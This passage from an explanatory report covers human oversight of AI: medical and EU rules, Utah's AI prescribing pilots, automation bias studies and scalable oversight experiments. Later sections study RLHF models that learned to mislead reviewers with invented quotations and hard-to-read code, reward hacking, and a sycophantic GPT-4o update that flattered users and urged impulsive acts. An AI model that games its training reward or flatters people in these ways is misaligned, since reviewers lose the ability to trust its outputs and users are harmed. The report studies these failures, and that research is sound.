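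The fourth criterion would have helped with the pneumonia model. A doctor who reads "low risk, partly because of asthma" has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. But the criterion covers what doctors are given to review a recommendation, and a doctor with all the right information can still approve a bad one. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to check whether their design meets the criterion. It doesn't ask them to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians reject, though researchers can measure this by experiment.

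Software that passes is exempt from regulation as a medical device, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The clinician's judgement then takes the place of FDA's review, so if the clinician misses an error, no earlier FDA check will have caught it.

The EU's AI Act treats human oversight as an addition to other safeguards. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

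- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Other articles of the Act set requirements for accuracy and risk management, and require organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If these other safeguards work, a failed human check should do less damage under the Act than under the FDA exemption.

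Some of these abilities are much easier to provide than others. A developer can add a stop button and a company can give its staff permission to use it, but staff may still not know when to press it, which was Wiener's worry in 1960. People who know about automation bias can also still be subject to it. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify well how much overseers must understand. For AI research, they propose that independent auditors test this understanding by questioning the people responsible for a piece of work, without letting them use AI to answer. Work on it would stop if they could not explain it.

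Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Most of this is not yet in force. The Act originally set start dates of 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

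### Utah's staged check on AI prescriptions

Nolla's AI prescribing pilot in Utah starts with a doctor approving every prescription and then loosens the check in stages. Adults who sign up can get initial prescriptions and refills for acne treatments without visiting a doctor. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027.

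The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a contract between the state and the company, relaxes certain state rules for twelve months and states that Utah does not endorse the product. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's outputs.

Much of the protection comes from limits on what the system can do. It prescribes only topical treatments, excludes severe acne and chooses from treatment pathways that people have approved in advance. These limits lower *C*, the loss from a bad output. If the worst likely outcome is irritated skin, a fairly inaccurate check may be good enough, or no check may be needed at all. More serious failures are still possible. For example, the system could treat a skin cancer as acne, and the patient could delay seeing a dermatologist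 as a result.

For the first 100 patients, a licensed physician reviews and approves each prescription before the patient receives it. This is the only stage with full inspection. The physician can catch a treatment that doesn't suit the skin shown in the photograph or that conflicts with the patient's answers. But the system works from facial images and structured clinical data, and the physician presumably sees much the same information. Neither can take account of an allergy or a pregnancy that the patient didn't mention. The stage is also likely to miss rare problems because it covers so few patients. If a failure affects one patient in a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that it won't occur among the first hundred.

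A clean record in this stage is also hard to interpret. If the physician approves every prescription, the system may be very good, or the physician may have begun to trust it and stopped looking closely. To find out which, someone would have to plant errors among the prescriptions or ask the physician to choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice.

In the second stage, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. ASCO AI in Oncology describes this stage as covering 500 patients, while other coverage says it ends at the 500th patient. The physician can find the same kinds of error as before and, with more cases to compare, has a better chance of noticing a pattern, such as a treatment that the system recommends too often. But by the time the physician objects, the patient may already have used the cream. For a mild topical drug, a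 day's delay usually matters little, because the physician can tell the patient to stop. The same arrangement would be dangerous for a drug that can cause severe harm with one dose.

In the third stage, a physician reviews a sample of prescriptions each week. This works well for common errors but poorly for rare ones. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and the physician reviews 50. If a software update causes mistakes in a tenth of prescriptions, the sample will almost certainly include some. If only two of the 1,000 are bad, the sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and the physician still has to recognise it. The sample can show that the system is getting worse overall, but it gives almost no protection to a patient with an unusual problem.

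No stage covers harm that appears only later, unless patients report it or someone follows up with them. Patients can report a bad reaction when they request a refill. The agreement also allows Nolla to share de-identified patient data with state-vetted outside auditors, who could look for problems that no single prescription reveals.

Utah had already tried staged checks with riskier drugs. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The system covers 192 drugs, and physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

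In April, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending that pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that each such agreement is a controlled test of whether a company can use AI safely enough to deserve temporary relief from the rules.

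The advocacy group Public Citizen also objected to treating renewals as routine. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argued that a prescriber may need to judge whether the patient's condition has changed, blood tests are overdue or side effects have appeared. If nobody has collected those facts, a doctor reviewing the renewal cannot supply them by reading it more carefully.

Nolla's pilot may also face a legal problem. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review. FDA's guidance suggests it probably is. FDA counts any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, so Nolla's system would fail the first criterion for exemption because it uses facial photographs. Software that makes recommendations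 directly to patients doesn't qualify either.

### The case against requiring human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep discretion to override an algorithm, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green's first objection is that these policies assume people can judge the quality of algorithmic advice and decide when to override it, when research suggests that people are poor at both.

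The second objection follows from the first. If an agency can make a flawed algorithm acceptable by adding a human overseer, the policy helps the agency adopt it without making it safer. It also gives the agency and the software's seller someone else to blame. Green would therefore require the agency, before using an algorithm, to justify its use and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

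The objection is strongest where human review replaces another safeguard, as under the FDA exemption. It is weaker for Nolla's first stage, which is temporary and limited to low-risk drugs. It still matters there because the later stages depend partly on its results, and a physician who approves everything without looking closely would make the system appear safer than it is.

One reply is that catching errors was never the only reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list it as one of several roles a human can have in an automated decision. Another is accountability, which requires somebody to answer for the result. People may also want to contest a decision, and for that they need someone who will listen and has the power to change it.

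Green's argument is weaker against contestability, because the person who hears an appeal doesn't have to spot the error unaided. An applicant refused a loan can point out that the bank used the wrong income figure, which an official checking the refusal might never have discovered. But appeals work only for people who know something has gone wrong and can still benefit from a correction. A patient wrongly sent home with pneumonia may not learn of the mistake in time.

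Accountability is a weaker reason for having a person approve each output. Utah holds Nolla responsible for harm even in the stages where the system prescribes by itself, so someone is answerable without a doctor approving every prescription. Holding individual reviewers responsible may make them check more carefully, but it is hard to justify if they had no realistic way to detect the error.

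## How well people tell correct AI outputs from wrong ones

Experiments can measure whether reviewers can realistically spot a system's errors. The most useful ones report reviewers' accuracy separately for correct and wrong AI outputs, because an average can hide the difference. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 75% of the time will score 75% without catching any errors.

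### Predicting when an AI will fail

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) had 119 students predict whether a simulated spacecraft would land safely on the moon. The students first played 30 rounds of the landing game. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of 20 landings by a neural network and 20 by a human operator, and guessed how each would end. Correct guesses could earn them money, but they got no feedback between landings. The network and the human each landed safely in 60% of their recordings. The human tended to steady the craft over the landing pad and then bring it down, while the network often came down outside the pad and slid across the ground.

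Students who knew whether the network or the human operator was flying correctly predicted 61.6% of the network's successes and 54.2% of its failures. For the human, they predicted 69.8% of successes and 65.9% of failures. Counting each predicted failure as a rejected landing gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.4 for the network and 0.9 for the human. The students would have scored slightly better on the network's landings by answering "success" every time. Other students, who did not know who was flying, also did worse on the network, so the cause was probably its unfamiliar flying and not a prejudice against machines.

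The students didn't notice that they had predicted the human better than the network. Their estimates of how many guesses they had got right were close to the truth for the network but too low for the human. Students who landed more often in the game themselves were no better at predicting, though they believed they were.

These were novices watching an unfinished action, which is harder than reading a complete recommendation. But Wiener's operator is in much the same position, having to decide whether to stop a machine before the outcome is clear.

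### Nurses and radiologists given wrong advice

People who know a task can do worse with wrong advice than with none. Ohio State University engineers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. The university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) explains that participants always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

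The three researchers published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and summarised it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Nurses handled some of the cases with misleading predictions easily without AI. The percentages measure how much more concerned participants were about emergencies than about other patients, so a fall of 100% means they were equally concerned about both, and a larger fall means they were more concerned about the patients who were not emergencies.

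This damage might not show up in an average. If every prediction were as good or as misleading as those extremes, the AI would still improve the average score even if up to about a third of them were misleading. But the average gives every case equal weight, even though overlooking a patient who is about to collapse is much worse than checking on a stable one.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects people from wrong advice. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for mammogram findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but that the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

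A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. The table shows the results of both studies by experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Brain scans rated normal, no AI | Same scans rated normal, false AI finding |
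|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

With correct suggestions, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. A hospital that tested them only on those cases would conclude that experience hardly mattered. With wrong suggestions, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got most ratings wrong. These figures don't show how accurate the radiologists would have been without suggestions, so part of each group's drop in accuracy may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion.

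The brain scan study does have an unaided baseline, and false findings had no visible effect on its most experienced readers, but that result comes from only 30 readings. A false finding may also be easier for an expert to catch than an aneurysm the AI overlooked, because the AI has marked the exact spot to check.

These studies measure automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, as a loss of accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support helped them greatly, while incorrect support lowered their accuracy to well below the baseline. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. Reviewers would then be least likely to object when nobody else can easily check the output either.

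Reviewers can also fail to benefit from a correct output. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians, some with access to a language model, worked through written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The scores don't show whether physicians rejected the model's good advice or never asked for it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of information because it comes from an algorithm, as the opposite of automation bias. Warning reviewers to be more sceptical of AI may therefore reduce automation bias but worsen algorithm aversion.

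### Whether explanations help

In the nurse study, adding annotations to the AI's predictions made no significant difference. The annotations pointed to data about the patient and sometimes didn't support the prediction beside them, so the study tested a version of what developers often hope, that reviewers will notice when an AI gives bad reasons. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that it "swept everything else away". Annotations shown without a prediction helped and misled participants in the same way as the predictions did, but less strongly.

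The explanations in that study neither helped participants catch errors nor clearly made them more likely to agree. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that visual or written reasons for an AI's decisions don't consistently reduce automation bias, and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. This makes sense if people take the mere presence of reasons as a sign of quality. An explanation could still help a reviewer who checks it against something independent, as doctors did when they recognised the asthma rule in the pneumonia model.

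### When people and AI do better together

A person and an AI can be more accurate together than either is alone only if the person corrects more of the AI's wrong answers than they spoil right ones. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, and the person keeps a share *r* of its right answers and corrects a share *w* of its wrong ones. Their joint accuracy is then *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*, which is higher than the AI's alone only if (1 − *a*)*w* is greater than *a*(1 − *r*). If the AI is right 75% of the time, a person who overrules 3% of its right answers must correct more than 9% of its wrong ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same person must correct more than 57%.

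People often fail to tell correct AI outputs from wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, and found that combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that the combination usually beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. Combinations lost accuracy in decision-making tasks but gained in content-creation tasks.

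This gives limited support to premise 5 of the argument for loss of control, which says that people become less able to tell good outputs from bad as AI systems surpass them. Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023. The comparison is also demanding, because a combination of people and AI can do better than people alone and still fall short of the AI alone. Finally, accuracy counts every error equally, so reviewers who make many minor outputs worse but stop a few disasters may lower accuracy and still prevent harm.

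An experiment by Bowman and colleagues had more encouraging results. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did better than either people or the model alone, both on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. Bowman and colleagues thought participants succeeded partly because they questioned the model, for example by cross-examining it or asking for specific facts.

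Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation for the MMLU result. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On the MMLU questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had been exposing the model's errors, longer conversations should have helped.

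A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anyone detecting an error in the model's output. For example, suppose the person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model gets 70% right, spread evenly over all the questions. This strategy then scores 82%. But the advantage disappears once the model correctly answers everything the person knows, because the same strategy then scores only 70%.

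The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants worked this way. People probably ask more questions when a problem is hard, and they are more likely to get hard problems wrong, so longer conversations could accompany errors without causing them. On QuALITY, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation doesn't cover the gains on that test, where people and models may have contributed different reading skills.

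### Checking a model that knows more

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants probably could not answer themselves. The questions came from contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each had two possible answers. The model answered three-quarters of the questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

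In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. For each one, they gave an initial answer, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then gave a final answer. The instructions included the questioning strategies that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants. Before chatting, half the participants also read an argument by the model for each of the two possible answers. This was meant to counter *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe.

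Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Offering a £6 bonus made no significant difference.

Each of the 192 participants got one question that the model had answered wrong when asked directly. By a rough count from the published figures, 72 of them answered theirs correctly, but participants gave about 100 wrong answers to the other 576 questions, which the model had answered correctly. They therefore lost more correct answers by doubting the model than they gained.

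Even the 72 successes overstate how well people detected errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the correct answer during the chat. In another 12, the participant succeeded for other reasons, such as entering the opposite of the answer they intended. That leaves 40 people, or 21% of the 192, who got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its responses. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

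On questions the model got wrong, participants who had read arguments for both sides were significantly more accurate than those who had not. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much participants improved during the chat. Only the group that had not read the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone.

This benefit might come from better judgement or from more general doubt. Participants who saw both sides moved less towards the model's answer overall, which is consistent with general doubt. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right, which suggests better judgement. However, when they directly tested whether the arguments helped people separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones, they found no significant effect. Participants who saw both sides also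 gave less accurate probabilities, because they were less confident in a model that was usually right. The comparison on wrong answers was exploratory and needs replication, but it is a hopeful sign for debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then searched the web for about 20 minutes without using other AI tools. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help check its answer.

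The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it, and the difference was not significant. In the first of two waves, people with the list did slightly but significantly worse. Experts had judged only about 40% of the list's suggestions likely to send a non-expert in a useful direction. The participants spent roughly 1,700 hours in total on research and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread.

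Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answers rose during their research, even when the answers were wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research gave them some information about which answers were correct. But a reviewer who becomes more convinced of a wrong answer is worse off than before. The same thing happened in the second wave, when participants earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they answered correctly.

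Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. An explanation usually contains many true statements, and participants may have become more confident in the conclusion each time they confirmed one. Another possible cause is that GPT-4 learned from text much like what participants found online, so a question that misled the model might also mislead someone who searched the web with an open mind. Researchers could separate the two causes by testing whether people's beliefs change in the same way when they research the same questions without seeing the model's answer.

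In a comparison group, ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. Results from such a small group mainly show how much individuals differ, but they suggest that a good researcher could have correctly answered some of the questions people got wrong after seeing GPT-4's answer.

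In the version published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, Recchia and colleagues write that their null results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested. They don't consider the results strong evidence against scalable oversight in general.

### Experts reviewing newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much weaker than current models, and the participants were not specialists in law, medicine or Lojban, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how well, for example, a surgeon would judge a current system's advice on surgery. The surgeon may immediately recognise an error that a freelancer can't find in 20 minutes. Experts also know which sources to trust and what test would settle a question.

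Lay participants are more informative about a different situation, in which the system knows more than any available reviewer. Researchers can't yet easily study that situation with top experts, because they need to know the right answers to score the results. Pairing non-experts with a more knowledgeable model creates a similar gap, but someone else can still establish the right answers. The match is imperfect, since an expert at the limits of their knowledge still has skills that a beginner lacks.

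The age of the models could bias the results in either direction. A model that is wrong a quarter of the time gives reviewers a lot of practice catching errors and often contradicts itself. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice, especially if training on human approval has made them more persuasive. On the other hand, people have had several more years to learn what AI gets wrong, though this may not help much. The nurse study's researchers say that neither experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from AI mistakes.

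*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) comes closer to testing how experts review a current system. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to build an AI judge of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos on science, mathematics and computing, and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten aspects such as accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, though they had told the experts that the AI could be wrong.

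The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 51% of scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Larger errors were easier to spot, but the experts still caught only 55% of planted scores that were four points off, the most a five-point scale allows.

These rates correspond to a *d′* of about 1.1. In the earlier worked example, where 1% of outputs are bad, a reviewer with this *d′* would bring the average value per output to −4.71. That is much better than the −9.01 from releasing everything, but worse than switching the system off. Real conditions could be harder, because the researchers had altered more than a quarter of the scores, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The researchers had also kept only planted errors that an expert could verify from the video.

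The participants were experts in teaching, but not in every subject they reviewed. In one video on cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI caught the error. On scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' own ratings moved closer to the reference after they saw the AI's comments. The study had no group that rated the videos twice without AI, so some of this improvement may have come from practice. A single researcher who had seen the AI's comments set the reference scores. This choice seems to have had little effect on the catch rates, since closely related measures hardly changed when Dong and colleagues recalculated them with other references.

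The planted errors affected the experts' own scores less than the low catch rate might suggest. The experts revised only 21% of their scores on the altered items, and not all of those revisions were towards the planted score. They had watched each video and committed to a score before they saw the AI's, whereas the nurses formed their judgements with the prediction already on the screen. Someone who misses an AI's error after scoring first may still have recorded the right answer.

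## How training can make errors harder for people to see

Dong and colleagues planted the wrong scores among the AI's judgements themselves, so no training had made those errors convincing. A language model's own errors, by contrast, usually come after developers have trained it to produce outputs that people approve of. In that training, an error that people approve of earns as much reward as a right answer. Training can therefore remove the errors that reviewers would have caught and leave the ones they would have missed.

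### How approval becomes the target

RLHF usually relies on a *reward model*, which learns to predict people's ratings. Developers then adjust the main model in many small steps towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Nothing in this process checks whether an output is right, so correctness matters only as far as it affects the ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three kinds of reward:

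- *True correctness* is what developers actually want. Establishing it often takes experts with no time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training.
- The *human rating* is what one reviewer with limited time thinks of the output.
- The *training reward* is an automatic imitation of the human rating, cheap enough to compute for every output during training.

Training directly raises only the training reward. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises this reward without doing what the developers wanted. The result is often obviously bad. Wen and colleagues give the example of a boat in a computer game that circled, hitting the same target again and again. Inspection becomes unreliable when the reward model and the reviewer miss the same errors. If raters tend to believe arguments that cite statistics, a reward model trained on their ratings will probably score such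 arguments highly too, and a model that learns to invent statistics will then fool both.

A made-up example shows how this changes the catch rate. Suppose 50% of a system's outputs are right, 40% are obviously wrong, and 10% are wrong but convincing. Reviewers approve 80% of the right outputs, 20% of the obviously wrong ones, and 80% of the convincing wrong ones. Suppose also that each round of training scales each kind's share of the outputs in proportion to how often reviewers approve it.

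| Rounds of training | Right | Obviously wrong | Convincingly wrong | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 68% |
| 1 | 71% | 14% | 14% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 16% | 32% |
| 3 | 82% | 1% | 16% | 24% |

Training has cut the system's errors from 50% of outputs to about 18%. But the reviewers now catch only a quarter of the errors, though they are as skilled as before. Someone who still relied on the catch rate measured before training would expect undetected errors in about 6% of outputs, when the true figure is about 13%. In the decision model, *p* and *t* have both fallen.

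The outcome also depends on whether the model can get better at the task. If it has no way to work out the answer, it will be right only by luck, but some of its arguments will sound more convincing than others. Training then reinforces the more convincing arguments, so people approve more of its answers even though no more of them are correct.

### An experiment with human reviewers

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks. One used QuALITY, the reading test from Bowman's experiment. A model chose between two answers to a question about a text of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The other used APPS, a collection of hard programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, which averaged 34 per problem.

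The team trained the question-answering model with two reward models. The task-specific one imitated people's judgements of such arguments. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so it studied how its reviewers worked. Because the reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the collection.

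The 35 people who reviewed the answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes for each question. Ten students with Python experience reviewed the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Miss rate, before and after RLHF |
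|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. A miss is the approval of a wrong output, which Wen and colleagues call a "false positive". They calculated the miss rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

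Greater leniency can't easily explain the results. About half of the answers to the reading questions were right, so reviewers who just approved more answers would have gained on the right ones much of what they lost on the wrong ones. But with the task-specific reward, their verdicts became less accurate than random guessing. Reviewers didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Most reviewers, including nine of the ten programmers, did worse after the model was trained.

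The reviewers' comments help explain what changed. Before training, the model often revealed its errors, for instance by starting to defend one answer and finishing by defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it invented quotations containing figures on the economic benefits of free access to research, and the reviewer cited those figures as a reason to agree. Recchia and colleagues found that people who corrected GPT-3.5 often did so because it contradicted itself. Training that removes contradictions could therefore remove one of the best clues a non-expert has.

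The trained model's programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read. Reviewers relied more on running tests, and wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests they ran. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of those supplied with the problem. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the supplied tests, but its clear layout let the reviewer find the mistake.

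Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people review 160 of the original 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, and the miss rate rose much less than with the imitation rewards. On the reading questions, reviewers often said they were unsure, because this training had not improved the model's arguments. The comparison suggests that the model learned to persuade because of flaws in the training reward, and that reinforcement learning alone would not have had this effect.

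### The dispute over shortened stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. But they examined the code for this experiment and found two problems that cast doubt on how far its results apply to ordinary RLHF.

One problem was that the model rarely received enough of the story to answer the question. The training code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, although Llama 2, the model in the experiment, could process about 4,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the answer. In their rerun of the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

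The other problem was that the reward model was given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. Since the model couldn't work out the answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could produce little except better-sounding arguments.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. The reward hacking disappeared, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

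However, when Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance and the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but can't by itself explain the reward hacking in the original run. They also counted training as reward hacking only if accuracy fell while the reward rose, so a model that became more persuasive with no change in accuracy wouldn't count, even though it could still mislead reviewers.

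Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings, and they didn't repeat the study with human reviewers. Their objection is weaker for the programming task. The study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most descriptions were complete, and training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which resembled what the reviewers did.

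According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that it had limited the information on purpose, because real reviewers often lack the time to check a long source. The study's reviewers had the full text, but three minutes is far too short to read 5,000 tokens. But the original paper doesn't mention that the model and the reward model weren't given the story, and it presents the training as standard practice, so readers could reasonably have taken the results as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does.

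They are not a good estimate of that. But people did approve more wrong outputs after training, even though nobody had set out to make the model misleading. The critique shows that the result can reverse when the model and the reward model both have the information they need, because being right is then a good way to earn reward.

Neither team tested the case that matters most for scalable oversight, in which the model has the information and its judge doesn't. In the original experiment, neither the model nor the judge had the full story, and in the corrected one, both did. A more capable system might know the right answer when its raters can't recognise it. Whether training favours right answers then depends on whether they still tend to look better to those raters. An experimenter could test this by giving the full story to the model but not to the reward model.

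### A ChatGPT update that users liked

Chandna and colleagues distinguish ratings by paid annotators from feedback by ordinary users, and point out that optimising for user feedback has already caused misleading behaviour in real products. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. It made the model more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

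OpenAI had added a reward based on whether users gave responses a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Its early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a thumbs-up can reward agreement even when it harms them. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the use of newer data and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, so the case doesn't show how much the user ratings contributed.

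The checks before release had some of the same weakness. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But the trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model, so it was unlikely to reveal problems with that feedback.

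Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the results of user trials were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when user trials look good. The testers were right, but one case can't show how often a vague suspicion is right.

The GPT-4o update is clear evidence that answers can win approval without being good, even in a widely used product. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of weekly users at 500 million. The update is weaker evidence that training hides errors from everyone, because within two days of the full release, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. A user may welcome one flattering answer, but people who see many can recognise the pattern, although this kind of detection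 works only after release.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

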